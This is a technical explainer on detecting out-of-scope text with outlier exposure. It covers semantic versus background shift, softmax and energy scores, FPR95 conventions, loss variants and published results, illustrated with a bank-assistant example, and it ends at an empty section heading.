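# Training text novelty detectors on real and language-model-generated outliers

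## What counts as novel text and how detectors are scored

A text novelty detector checks whether a piece of text is the kind a system is meant to handle. Text classifiers need this check because most of them put every input into one of a fixed set of categories. A classifier that sorts customer complaints, for example, will also assign a complaint category to a recipe or a page of computer code. A detector flags these inputs so that the system can pass them to a person or send a refusal.

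Research on the problem goes under several names, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes. In open-set recognition, a model learns some of the classes in a dataset and has to spot the rest at test time. Novelty detection, in the narrow sense, has a single known class, and anomaly detection allows for a few abnormal examples hidden in the training data. Out-of-distribution detection covers the widest range of set-ups and is the term most papers on text use. The methods overlap heavily, and many authors use the names interchangeably. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) proposed one of the shared methods, outlier exposure, which trains the detector on examples of text that does not belong, in the hope that it will then recognise other kinds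 of novelty. Those examples first came from existing corpora, and large language models can now write them on request. Testing whether that works requires a definition of "does not belong", and researchers have used quite different ones.

### A bank's assistant and its list

Suppose a bank's customer assistant handles ten kinds of request: blocked accounts, the amount owed on a bill, interest rates, ordering cheques, paying a bill, changing a PIN, reporting fraud, routing numbers, spending history and recent transactions. A message that asks for one of these is in-scope text, and any other message is novel text.

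The ten supported types of request come from a test that Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) built for *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* from CLINC150, a public collection of queries to a digital assistant. They took fifteen types of banking request and withheld five that closely resembled some of the others, including freezing an account and making a transfer. For this assistant, "please freeze my account" is near-scope text, which is novel but close to supported requests in topic and wording, while a request for a television show is far-from-scope text. With only five training examples per type of request, a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa caught 97.0% of the far-from-scope messages and 78.4% of the near-scope ones, while classifying 83.8% of supported messages correctly in both tests.

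Customers send both kinds because they have never seen the list. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran et al., 2019), the paper that introduced CLINC150, defines an out-of-scope query as one a user might reasonably make but the system does not support. It treats such queries as inevitable.

An assistant today may have no list of categories. *OffTopicEval* (2025), which tests whether language models stay within their assigned role, includes a "BankHelper" whose limits are set by a page of written instructions. It may handle balance inquiries, card activation and general banking questions, and it must refer wire transfers, loan applications and disputes to the bank's official channels. These limits are much vaguer than a set of ten labels. For example, BankHelper cannot process a loan application, but a detector that rejected the request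 as out of scope would stop BankHelper from following its instruction to refer it.

### Topic, style and service

Text can be novel in three ways. The topic or the whole task may change, as when someone pastes a maths exercise into a bank's chat window. The style or source may change while the task stays the same, as when a customer reports fraud in slang. Or the topic may be familiar, but the customer asks for a service the bank doesn't offer.

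In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) offer a useful way to separate semantic shift from background shift in text. They assume that any representation of a text x splits into two independent parts, semantic features φₛ(x) and background features φ_b(x). Background features have the same distribution whatever the correct label y is, so p(φ_b | y) = p(φ_b). Semantic features vary with the label, so p(φₛ | y) ≠ p(φₛ). A semantic shift is a change in the distribution of semantic features between training and use, and a background shift is the same kind of change in background features. If a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews is given book reviews, "book" replaces "movie" but "best" and "beautifully" still signal praise, so the shift is in the background. If a flight-booking system gets a request for meal vouchers, the shift is semantic.

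The book reviews show that topic is the wrong dividing line, since their topic is new but the classifier's task is the same. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (2023) makes the same point in terms of the set of possible labels, which normally stays the same when domain or style changes but gains new labels under semantic shift. For images, *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) similarly treats semantic shift and "covariate" shift, roughly the counterpart of background shift, as separate axes. An input can move along both at once.

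Benchmarks do not always respect the distinction. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023) does, with one group of tests that pairs datasets for the same task (two sets of film reviews, two sets of toxic comments) and another that withholds some classes of a single dataset. But *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) defines near-scope text as text from the same domain with different classes, and uses ToxiGen as a near-scope test for a toxicity classifier. ToxiGen is a collection of toxic and harmless statements, so a good toxicity classifier should be able to label them, and it is unclear whether it should reject them.

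Arora and colleagues exclude changes of task from the scheme because users usually know what a system is for. This is plausible for a sentiment classifier, but less so for a chat window on a bank's home page, given what Larson and colleagues observe about users. Abbas and colleagues have a practical reason to include changes of task, because a content filter that recognises maths and programming tasks can skip the resource-intensive check for harmful text.

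Suppose a customer sends a bank's assistant a supported request in slang, such as "yo some clown's been spending on my card". Arora and colleagues define the detection task as deciding whether an input is a sample from the training distribution, and by that standard the message may well be novel. By their own typology, however, only the background has shifted. When a system has a list of services, that list must determine what is in scope. The assistant can serve this request, so rejecting it is a false alarm. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, lean the same way when they note that many applications are better off handling mild shifts like this than flagging them.

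Slang may also violate the independence assumption. People who report fraud probably write more hastily than people who order cheques. If so, tone carries information about the category, so it is not a background feature under the definition. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the split is a simplification.

Suppose a customer asks a bank that sells no mortgages, "what rate would I pay on a 30-year mortgage?" The message fits none of the bank's categories, so the shift is semantic and the message is near-scope novel text. Almost every word in it could appear in a supported question about interest rates, and the same message would be in scope at a bank that offers mortgages. Whether a text is novel therefore depends on the list of supported services as well as the text itself. A detector has to identify requests outside that list, but examples of supported requests give only indirect evidence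 of where it ends.

In another case, annotators edited film reviews as lightly as possible to turn praise into criticism or the reverse. Arora and colleagues count this as a semantic shift because the words that signal the label have changed. But the correct label is still "positive" or "negative", so it is not a semantic shift by the survey's test, which requires a new label set. The label test is the better guide to what to reject, since a bank would want the equivalent message answered.

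### Scores and thresholds

Most detectors reduce the decision to a number. A novelty score rises as the input looks less familiar, and the system rejects any text that scores above a threshold. In-scope text above the threshold is a false alarm and novel text below it is a miss. Lowering the threshold buys fewer misses with more false alarms. (Some papers run the scale the other way, with low scores for novel text, which changes nothing of substance.)

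The simplest score comes from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). For an input x, a classifier with K categories computes K numbers called logits, f₁(x) to f_K(x). The softmax function takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all K exponentials, which gives K probabilities that add up to 1. The largest of these is the maximum softmax probability. A low value counts as a sign of novelty, so the novelty score is the negative of this probability.

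Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps information the softmax throws away. In its usual form the energy of an input is

E(x) = −log[exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x))]

and a higher energy means a more novel input. Say the bank's classifier had only three categories. One message produces the logits 12, 2 and 1, and another produces 7, −3 and −4. The gaps between the logits are the same, so the softmax gives the top category 99.99% both times. The energies are about −12 and −7. The second message drew a much weaker response from the network, and only the energy registers it. Liu and colleagues show a real pair of this kind from image classification, where a familiar and a novel picture had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

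Researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to compare scores without picking a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen novel text gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen in-scope text. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

Energy's advantage is inconsistent on text. Abbas and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on online comments and tested it on school maths problems, which are far outside its scope. Maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 41%, worse than guessing, because the classifier tended to be more confident about the maths than about the comments. Energy reached 55%. With a classifier of harmful chatbot answers, energy did better than maximum softmax probability on the same maths problems (92% against 82%) but worse on neighbouring categories of harm (66% against 72%).

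### Why a classifier can be confident about anything

A classifier can assign a high probability to an unfamiliar input partly because the probabilities must add up to 1 over the known categories, with no share set aside for "none of these", and because the exponential magnifies small differences. With two categories, a gap of 3 between the logits gives the higher one a probability of 95%. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%.

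A classifier can be confident about novel text because training teaches it only the features that tell its known categories apart. In an example from Li and colleagues, a network that separates cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if the aeroplane shares the feature the network uses to distinguish them. The network's top probability reflects uncertainty about which known label fits, not about whether any of them does. Zhang and colleagues found a similar case in banking. They took a message asking when a water bill was due, a request outside the supported categories, and blanked out "bill", "pay" and other words that such messages often share with supported questions about a bill's balance. The remaining fragments included "what day" and "my water", which still hinted at a date, but the classifier assigned the message to the bill-balance category with a confidence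 of 0.84.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input to a ReLU network by an ever larger factor drives the top probability toward 1. ReLU units pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, which makes the network piecewise linear. As the input is scaled up, it eventually stays within one linear piece, where each logit changes at its own constant rate, so the gap between the largest logit and the rest widens without limit. They point out that the proof does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a maximum, because it needs inputs that can grow without bound. It applies even less to text, because words cannot be scaled up. The mechanism still carries over, because a text network also extrapolates in directions its training data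 did not cover.

Confusing these quantities also causes false alarms. If a customer asks in one message how much she owes and whether her last payment went through, a classifier may split its probability between these two supported requests. The low maximum probability then looks like a sign of novelty. The direct evidence for this comes from images, where Li and colleagues found that pictures with several applicable known labels were hard to tell from novel ones, with an AUROC of about 60%.

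They conclude that scores of this kind measure the wrong thing and that no adjustment will fix them. They do show that nothing guarantees a link between label uncertainty and novelty, but on text the link often exists. When Arora and colleagues withheld classes from a collection of news and a collection of encyclopedia entries, maximum softmax probability separated withheld from known classes with AUROCs of 79% and 89%, respectively. Scoring each text by how predictable it was to a language model trained on in-scope text did worse, at 60% and 75%.

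With background shift the order reversed. The language-model score won on eleven of twelve dataset pairs. When a film-review classifier met reviews of businesses, the language-model score reached an AUROC of 99% and maximum softmax probability only 58%, little better than chance. But the classifier labelled 94.4% of the business reviews correctly, slightly more than it managed on film reviews. It was confident because it was right. At the bank this would be the slang message, and the "failure" to flag it is what the bank wants. (The semantic half of the comparison rests on two pairs, so it is the less secure half.)

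For this reason, some of the evidence against classifier scores deserves less weight. Li and colleagues took a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and set the threshold to accept 95% of in-scope text. The model also accepted more than 95% of SNLI and more than 92% of QNLI. SNLI poses the same task with different sentences, so high confidence on it isn't obviously a fault. The QNLI result is more damaging because the task is different: judging whether a sentence answers a question.

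### One name for two error rates

The AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed system uses only one, so papers also report the false positive rate at a fixed true positive rate, usually written FPR95. The true positive rate is the share of positives that the detector labels positive, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives that it labels positive. Both rates depend on which class counts as positive, and the papers differ on this.

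Hendrycks and colleagues count outliers as positives. They set the threshold to catch 95% of the novel text (90% in their text experiments), and their false positive rate is the share of in-scope text wrongly rejected at that threshold. Arora and colleagues do the same but call the figure the "false alarm rate", which is unambiguous. Abbas and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Li and colleagues count in-scope text as positive. They set the threshold to accept 95% of in-scope text, and their false positive rate is the share of novel text that the detector misses. The AUROC is the same under either convention because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note, swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the scores leaves it unchanged.

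The two figures can differ widely. In an invented example, the bank tests its detector on 20 supported messages and 20 novel ones.

| Message | Number | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| Supported request, plainly worded | 18 | 0.10 |
| Supported request in slang | 1 | 0.50 |
| Two supported requests in one message | 1 | 0.70 |
| Question about television or sport | 10 | 0.90 |
| Question about a mortgage | 9 | 0.40 |
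| Mortgage question worded like a supported one | 1 | 0.05 |

Under Hendrycks and colleagues' convention, the detector must catch 19 of the 20 novel messages, which it does at a threshold of 0.30. Two of the 20 supported messages score above 0.30, so the FPR95 is 10%. Under Abbas and colleagues' convention, the detector must accept 19 of the 20 supported messages, which requires a threshold of about 0.60. All ten mortgage questions, half of the novel messages, score below that threshold, so the FPR95 is 50%. Both calculations use the same detector and messages, and the AUROC is 90.5% in each. With other scores, the first FPR95 could be the larger one, so neither figure can be converted into the other.

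The second convention is closer to an operator's real situation, because the bank has plenty of supported messages and can set a threshold on those alone. To set one that catches 95% of novel text, it would need a sample of the novel text it will meet, which it doesn't have. If Larson and colleagues are right about assistants, the second convention also reports the more serious mistake, because a miss gives the customer a completely wrong answer, while a false alarm only prompts her to rephrase or tells her what the system can do.

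If 10,000 supported messages and 200 novel ones arrive in a day, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate turns away 500 customers with legitimate requests. Even if it caught every novel message, 500 of its 700 rejections would be wrong. FPR95 and AUROC don't measure this problem because neither depends on how common novel text is.

Both figures also depend on which novel text the tester happened to collect. If the bank's threshold stays at 0.60 and the only novel text in the test is the questions about television and sport, the detector misses none of them and its AUROC is 100%. If the only novel text is the mortgage questions, it misses all of them and its AUROC is 81%.

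## The outlier exposure objective and its first results on text

A classifier that learns only from supported requests gets no training signal about anything else. Outlier exposure adds the missing signal as a second term in the training loss. In the form that Hendrycks and colleagues gave it in 2018, training minimises

total loss = mean of L(f(x), y) over in-scope texts + λ × mean of L_OE(f(x′), f(x), y) over training outliers

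Here x is an in-scope text with the label y, and x′ is a training outlier. L is the model's original loss, which for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct category. L_OE is the new loss, weighted by λ, and setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training. L_OE can also depend on f(x) and y because some versions compare each outlier with an in-scope example, but the version for text classifiers uses only the outlier. Hendrycks and colleagues did not specify the form of L_OE, so that it can be chosen to match the score the detector uses.

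An operator wants a low loss on the novel text that will arrive in use, but nobody can compute that loss in advance. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that, under certain assumptions, the total loss in use has an upper bound that rises with the distance between the training outliers and the real novel inputs. A large distance weakens this guarantee, but it doesn't prove that the detector will fail.

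### Training toward an even split

For a classifier whose novelty score is the negative of the maximum softmax probability, Hendrycks and colleagues used the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution. If p₁(x′) to p_K(x′) are the probabilities that the classifier gives an outlier across its K categories, the loss is

L_OE = −(1/K) × [log p₁(x′) + … + log p_K(x′)]

Suppose a classifier with four categories gives an outlier the probabilities 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. The natural logarithms are −0.163 for the first and −2.996 for each of the others, so the loss is (0.163 + 3 × 2.996) / 4, or about 2.29 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). An even split of 0.25 each gives the minimum loss, log 4, or about 1.39 nats. A more confident prediction of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 raises the loss to about 3.46 nats.

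The derivative of this loss with respect to each logit is the category's probability minus 1/K. In the first example, the derivative is 0.60 for the top category and −0.20 for each of the other three, so training lowers the top logit and raises the others until all four are equal.

At test time, the detector still uses the maximum softmax probability as its score. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried the cross-entropy itself as the score, since it uses all K probabilities. On images, this helped most when there were many categories. For CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, the false alarm rate at 95% detection fell from 38.5% to 33.3%.

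Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what a perfectly trained classifier would output under this loss. Let r(x) be the probability that x came from the in-scope data and not from the training outliers, and let q(y | x) be the correct probability of category y if x is in scope. The classifier then outputs

p(y | x) = r(x) × q(y | x) + (1 − r(x)) / K

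The second term is the same for every category, so the most probable category is the one an ordinary classifier would pick. Outlier exposure therefore does not reduce accuracy in the ideal case.

The score is the maximum of these probabilities, so it mixes doubt about scope with doubt about the category. In a bank classifier with four categories, a message that is plainly in scope but asks for two supported services has r = 1 and q = 0.5 for each, so its maximum is 0.5. A message that fits one category perfectly but is twice as likely to be an outlier as a supported request has r = 1/3 and q = 1, and its maximum is also 0.5. Even perfect training therefore doesn't remove the false alarms on double requests. The problem is worse with only two categories. A film review with equal praise and criticism gets 0.5 however obviously it is a film review, and so does a text that is certainly an outlier.

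### Energy margins, an extra category and a separate output

Liu and colleagues train the energy directly. They choose two margins, m_in and m_out, with m_in the lower, and add the penalty

mean of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² over in-scope inputs + mean of max(0, m_out − E(x′))² over outliers

An in-scope input costs nothing once its energy is below m_in, and an outlier costs nothing once its energy is above m_out. (The paper prints the candidate values for the two margins the wrong way round. As printed, they would force no gap at all.)

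An outlier with logits 7, −3 and −4, like the earlier message, has an energy of about −7. With m_out = −5, its loss is 2², or 4. Training can remove this loss by lowering all three logits by 2, which leaves the top probability at 99.99%. After this kind of training, the detector has to use the energy, because the top softmax probability may be as high as before. The uniform loss for the same outlier is 7.0 nats, against a minimum of 1.1, but it reaches that minimum whenever the three logits are equal, whatever their value, so minimizing it does not determine the energy.

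The energy loss did better than the uniform loss on images. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same network on the same outliers with each loss and set the threshold to accept 95% of in-scope images. The share of outliers wrongly accepted fell from 8.5% with the uniform loss to 3.3% with the energy loss on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and from 58.1% to 47.6% on CIFAR-100.

Another option is to give the classifier an extra category, K + 1, that means "none of these". Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, label every training outlier with this category and train as usual, so the loss on an outlier x′ is −log p_{K+1}(x′) and there is no λ to tune. The novelty score is the probability of the extra category. Hendrycks and colleagues had tried such a "reject class" and found it less competitive than the uniform loss.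 Thulasidasan and colleagues report that it does better, on both images and text. Some of their image gains are large, but they took the figures for competing methods from other papers, and their own runs varied a lot. With CIFAR-100 as the in-scope data and photographs of house numbers as the novel input, their false alarm rate at 95% detection was 40.5%, plus or minus 12 points, compared with a published 42.9% for the uniform loss.

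The disagreement may partly depend on which probability the detector uses as its score. According to Bitterwolf and colleagues, the extra category's ideal probability is 1 − r(x). The largest probability among the known categories is r(x) times the largest q(y | x), so a score based on it again mixes whether a text is in scope with how clearly it belongs to one category.

A separate binary head, added as one more output on the same network, estimates the probability r(x) that a text is in scope. Its loss is −log r(x) for an in-scope text and −log(1 − r(x)) for an outlier, and the novelty score is 1 − r(x). The K category outputs keep their ordinary loss, so outliers affect them only through the layers they share with the head. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a similar method on images, using an existing classifier design that already had a confidence output. Training that output on outliers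 as well reduced the false alarm rate at 95% detection on CIFAR-10 from 38.7% to 20.8%.

| Variant | Loss on a training outlier | Novelty score | What the ideal score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform loss | Cross-entropy to an even split over K categories | Negative maximum softmax probability | Scope mixed with certainty about the category |
| Energy margin | Squared shortfall below m_out | Energy | Scope, 1 − r(x) |
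| Extra category | −log p_{K+1}(x′) | Probability of the extra category | Scope, 1 − r(x) |
| Binary head | −log(1 − r(x′)) | 1 − r(x) | Scope, 1 − r(x) |

The last column comes from Bitterwolf and colleagues and assumes unlimited data and perfect training. The ideal energy value moves linearly from m_out to m_in as r(x) goes from 0 to 1, so energy ranks inputs in the same order as the other two. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the variants the same way on images, all of them performed similarly. This is hard to reconcile with the performance gap that Liu and colleagues found under matched training, also on images. For text, there is no strong reason to expect one loss to do much better than the others. The uniform loss is still used as a base. For example, *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty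 when confidence on in-scope images doesn't exceed confidence on outliers by a set margin.

### What it costs in accuracy

Real networks fall short of the ideal, so adding a second loss could make classification worse. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ to keep the effect on classification accuracy negligible, using 0.5 for images and 1 for text. On CIFAR-10, the classification error rose from 5.16% to 5.27% when they fine-tuned an already trained classifier, but fell to 4.26% when they included the outliers from the start of training. Liu and colleagues report that fine-tuning with the energy loss lowered the error from 5.16% to 4.87% on CIFAR-10 and raised it from 24.04% to 24.58% on CIFAR-100.

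These are errors on pictures much like the ones in training. When Li and colleagues tested pictures of the same ten kinds of object under changed conditions, outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10%. They attribute the drop to the objective itself, which trains the network to be uncertain on a very wide set of inputs, some of which may resemble in-scope inputs in an unfamiliar style.

In the bank example, the equivalent input is the fraud report written in slang. If training on outliers also makes the classifier less confident on informal writing, it will wrongly flag more supported requests as outliers and miscategorize more of those it accepts. The evidence is from images, and text classifiers may be less affected. But a test on ordinary supported messages would not reveal the problem, so a bank should also measure accuracy on supported requests with unusual wording.

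### The 2018 text classifiers

For text, Hendrycks and colleagues used two-layer GRUs (gated recurrent units), networks that read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary. They trained one classifier on each of three datasets: posts from 20 internet newsgroups, the TREC collection of short questions in 50 categories, and film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), labelled positive or negative. They trained each classifier for five passes through its training data, then fine-tuned a copy for two more passes with the uniform loss and λ = 1.

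The training outliers were single sentences from WikiText-2, a corpus of Wikipedia articles. Filters removed low-quality sentences, and preprocessing made the rest more similar to the in-scope text, which improved detection considerably. The novel text came from ten sources not used in training. Every result is an average over ten runs.

| In-scope text | False alarms at 90% detection, before | After | AUROC, before | After |
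|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 42.4% | 4.9% | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| TREC | 43.5% | 0.8% | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| SST | 74.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 89.3% |

(An appendix gives the final SST false alarm rate as 25.3%, but the ten results printed above that figure average 27.3%.)

These are big improvements, though a false alarm rate of 27.3% on film reviews is still high. The tests contained one novel text for every five in-scope texts. With 100 novel texts and 500 film reviews, a detector that catches 90 of the novel texts would also reject about 375 of the reviews before outlier exposure and about 137 after it. Only about 40% of its rejections would be correct even after outlier exposure. The TREC detector would reject four of its 500 in-scope questions, and about 96% of its rejections would be correct.

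SST's two categories may explain some of the gap. An even split over two categories gives a top probability of 0.5, which a lukewarm review also gets. Over TREC's 50 categories, an even split gives a top probability of 0.02, far below that of almost any real question. The order of the three results fits this explanation, but the datasets also differ in other ways, and the SST classifier was already the worst detector before it was trained on outliers.

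### Language models as detectors

A language model can also serve as a detector, without using categories. It predicts each word from the words before it, and its novelty score is the average surprise per word, in bits. Hendrycks and colleagues trained word-level and character-level versions of such a model on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text.

The outlier loss is again a cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, now over the whole vocabulary and at every position in the outlier. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a uniform prediction gives each word a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the loss is log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, whichever word comes next. Training thus pushes the score of outlier text toward 13.3 bits per word, while the ordinary loss keeps in-scope text predictable. The equivalent of lower classification accuracy here would be worse predictions on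 in-scope text.

The outliers again came from WikiText-2, and the novel text came from the English Web Treebank, which contains questions and answers, emails, newsgroup posts, reviews and weblogs. Each test sequence was 70 words or 150 characters long. The model started each one with no memory of the previous text, because keeping that memory would have made the task much easier.

The word model's false alarm rate at 90% detection fell from 48.5% to 0.98%. The character model's fell only from 99.0% to 89.4%, which would make it useless at that threshold, although its AUROC rose from 77.5% to a fair 86.3%. The two measures can differ this much because the false alarm rate depends on the novel text that is hardest to detect. To catch 90% of novel text, the threshold must be low enough to flag all but the least surprising tenth. If that tenth looks more predictable than nearly all in-scope text,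 almost all in-scope text will be flagged too, however well the model handles the rest of the novel text.

The character model improved much more on some sources than on others. False alarms fell from 96.9% to 49.9% on questions and answers and from 99.0% to 74.6% on reviews, but they barely changed on newsgroup posts (99.8% to 99.4%) and stayed at 100% on weblogs. (The final figures for all five sources average 82.9%, not the 89.4% printed in the paper, though either result is poor.) For this model, Hendrycks and colleagues also lowercased the outliers and deleted characters that never occur in the Penn Treebank. This may have removed some easy cues and so reduced the gain, but they did not test it.

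### How far the test text was from scope

The classifiers were tested on ten sources of novel text: short sentences written for an inference task (SNLI), film reviews from IMDB, image captions, the English side of a translation test, Yelp restaurant reviews and the five parts of the English Web Treebank. Near-scope text is usually made by withholding categories from the in-scope dataset, but none of the ten sources was made this way. The equivalent for the bank would be to train the detector with Wikipedia sentences as outliers and test it on captions, emails and restaurant reviews, but not on questions about mortgages.

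A detector can pass many of these tests without learning scope in the sense that matters to an operator. Every in-scope text in TREC is a question, and most sentences in Wikipedia are not, so a network could learn only to recognise short questions and still do very well against captions, reviews and weblogs. The detector's false alarm rate was below 1% on nine of the ten sources, as one would expect from this shortcut, but a detector that had learned something better could also produce that result.

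Some of the sources do resemble in-scope text. IMDB contains film reviews, as SST does, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe the two as statistically similar. To detect 90% of IMDB reviews, the SST detector had to reject 83.1% of in-scope reviews before outlier exposure and 32.6% after it. This drop counts as progress on the benchmark, but a sentiment classifier should label IMDB reviews rather than reject them. The same is true of the Yelp reviews and the reviews in the English Web Treebank, so a detector scores better on three of SST's ten tests by rejecting text that the classifier might handle well.

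The paper's image experiments did include near-scope tests, and some of the gains disappeared there. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a classifier of 365 kinds of scene to a huge collection of object photographs. Averaged over eight kinds of novel image, the false-alarm rate at 95% detection fell from 63.5% to 28.2%, but on photographs of 69 further kinds of scene it went from 87.3% to 87.5%. For a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on novel pictures from CIFAR-10, the rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%. With CIFAR-10 in scope and CIFAR-100 as the novel set, it fell from 43.5% to 28.0%, so the method does not always fail on near-scope images. The 2018 text experiments included no near-scope test, so we cannot tell from them which of these patterns holds for language.

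### What changes with pretrained transformers

The GRUs of 2018 learned from a few thousand labelled texts, whereas a pretrained transformer such as RoBERTa learns from an enormous amount of general text before it is fine-tuned on the task. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020) compared the two generations of model without outlier exposure, using the maximum softmax probability of sentiment classifiers to detect text from 20 Newsgroups, image captions and other sources. The pretrained transformers were consistently the best detectors, though they left room for improvement. Pretraining may therefore provide part of the benefit that GRUs got from outlier exposure.

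Some follow-up work cannot show how large that part is, because its set-up is close to the 2018 one. *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) used the same three in-scope datasets and the same WikiText-2 outliers. Thulasidasan and colleagues did too, and they tested on five of the original ten sources and compared their text results only with the figures published in 2018.

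Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers*, applied a uniform loss to RoBERTa, but their outliers were in-scope sentences with the most telling words masked out rather than real text from another corpus. They scored inputs by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's internal representation lies from the nearest category's cluster, allowing for the clusters' spread. They also tried a contrastive loss, which pulls the representations of texts in the same category together and pushes those of different categories apart, and treated the outliers as a category of their own. The figures below are AUROCs, averaged over five runs.

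| In-scope and novel text | No outliers, maximum softmax | No outliers, Mahalanobis | Uniform loss | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 requests, out-of-scope requests | 95.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 97.5% |
| SST film reviews, Yelp reviews | 67.1% | 64.6% | 85.7% | 92.8% |
| IMDB reviews, the same reviews edited to reverse the verdict | 59.5% | 60.5% | 61.0% | 61.2% |

The uniform loss is best compared with the second column of figures. Kim and colleagues say they use Mahalanobis distance throughout their comparison of losses, but their printed baseline matches their own results for maximum softmax probability. Against the Mahalanobis baseline, the uniform loss's gain on CLINC150 shrinks from 1.7 points to 0.1.

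The one large gain, about 21 points, is on Yelp reviews, where rejection is as hard to justify as it is for the edited film reviews. Only CLINC150 contains text that the system plainly should reject, and RoBERTa already detected that text well without training on any outliers. Kim and colleagues argue that the uniform loss is weaker than the contrastive one because it constrains only the network's output, not its internal representation. The table is consistent with that, although the contrastive loss is ahead by just 0.6 points on CLINC150.

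They also ran a near-scope test, with the five most common categories of a news collection in scope and the other 36 as novel. The contrastive loss with masked outliers reached an AUROC of 81.8%, against 79.8% for plain RoBERTa using the same novelty score. The same kind of contrastive loss reached 80.2% without any outliers, so the outliers added about 1.6 points. None of these results measure what WikiText-2 sentences would add to RoBERTa, and masked sentences may be poor outliers for news. But a classifier that starts at 97% on out-of-scope requests cannot gain the 15 points of AUROC that the GRU gained on 20 Newsgroups, and a pretrained transformer still has the most room to improve on near-scope text.

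## Why the training outliers determine what a detector misses

Outlier exposure with the uniform loss trains the detector to make confident predictions on in-scope text and to assign equal probability to every class on training outliers. These aims conflict for any text that could have come from either source. The best compromise depends on how common the text is in each source, and its formula also shows where the training outliers have no effect on the detector's output.

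### The best prediction for a single text

Let p_in(x) be the density of in-scope text at x, which for text is simply the probability of x among supported requests, and let p_aux(x) be the density of training outliers there. As before, K is the number of categories, q(y | x) is the correct probability of category y if x is in scope, and p(y | x) is the classifier's output. The text x contributes this much to the expected loss:

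−p_in(x) × Σ q(y | x) log p(y | x) − λ × p_aux(x) × Σ (1/K) log p(y | x)

Each sum runs over the K categories. Both contain the logarithms of the same outputs, so they combine into −Σ w(y) log p(y | x), where

w(y) = p_in(x) × q(y | x) + λ × p_aux(x) / K

The outputs must add up to 1. Minimising the loss under that constraint, with a Lagrange multiplier β, gives w(y) / p(y | x) = β for every category. Each output is therefore proportional to its weight, and since the weights add up to p_in(x) + λ × p_aux(x), the best prediction is

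p(y | x) = [p_in(x) × q(y | x) + λ × p_aux(x) / K] / [p_in(x) + λ × p_aux(x)]

This is the earlier formula from Bitterwolf and colleagues with r(x) written out as p_in(x) / [p_in(x) + λ × p_aux(x)].

With four categories and λ = 1, a text whose category would be certain if it were in scope gets a top probability of 1 where there are no training outliers. The top probability falls to (1 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.625 where outliers and in-scope texts are equally dense. It falls to (1 + 9 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.325 where outliers are nine times as dense, still a little above the even split of 0.25.

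λ and p_aux appear only as a product, so halving λ has the same effect as halving the density of outliers everywhere. With λ = 0.5, the top probability at equal densities rises from 0.625 to 0.75. An operator can use λ to make the detector stricter or more lenient where there are outliers. It does nothing where there are none.

The formula also depends only on the ratio of the two densities, so a text can be extremely unlikely in both collections and still look in scope. Suppose a language model trained on the bank's messages gives a mortgage question a probability of 10⁻²⁰, and one trained on Wikipedia gives it 10⁻²⁶. The first number is a million times the second, so if these were the true densities, the best top probability would be above 0.999.

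Where both densities are zero, the formula becomes 0/0. The network's output there doesn't affect the expected training loss, so the score depends on how the network extrapolates. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore suggest choosing outliers from a distribution that covers every possible input. Random strings of words would meet this requirement for text, but almost none of them would resemble what a customer writes.

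Almost every message a customer sends is absent from the training set, including the supported ones. A classifier handles a new fraud report because the report resembles old ones in features the network has learned. Whether training controls a new message's score therefore depends on how closely the message resembles the training examples, and the training data influence which features count toward that resemblance.

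### Every detector of this kind measures a ratio

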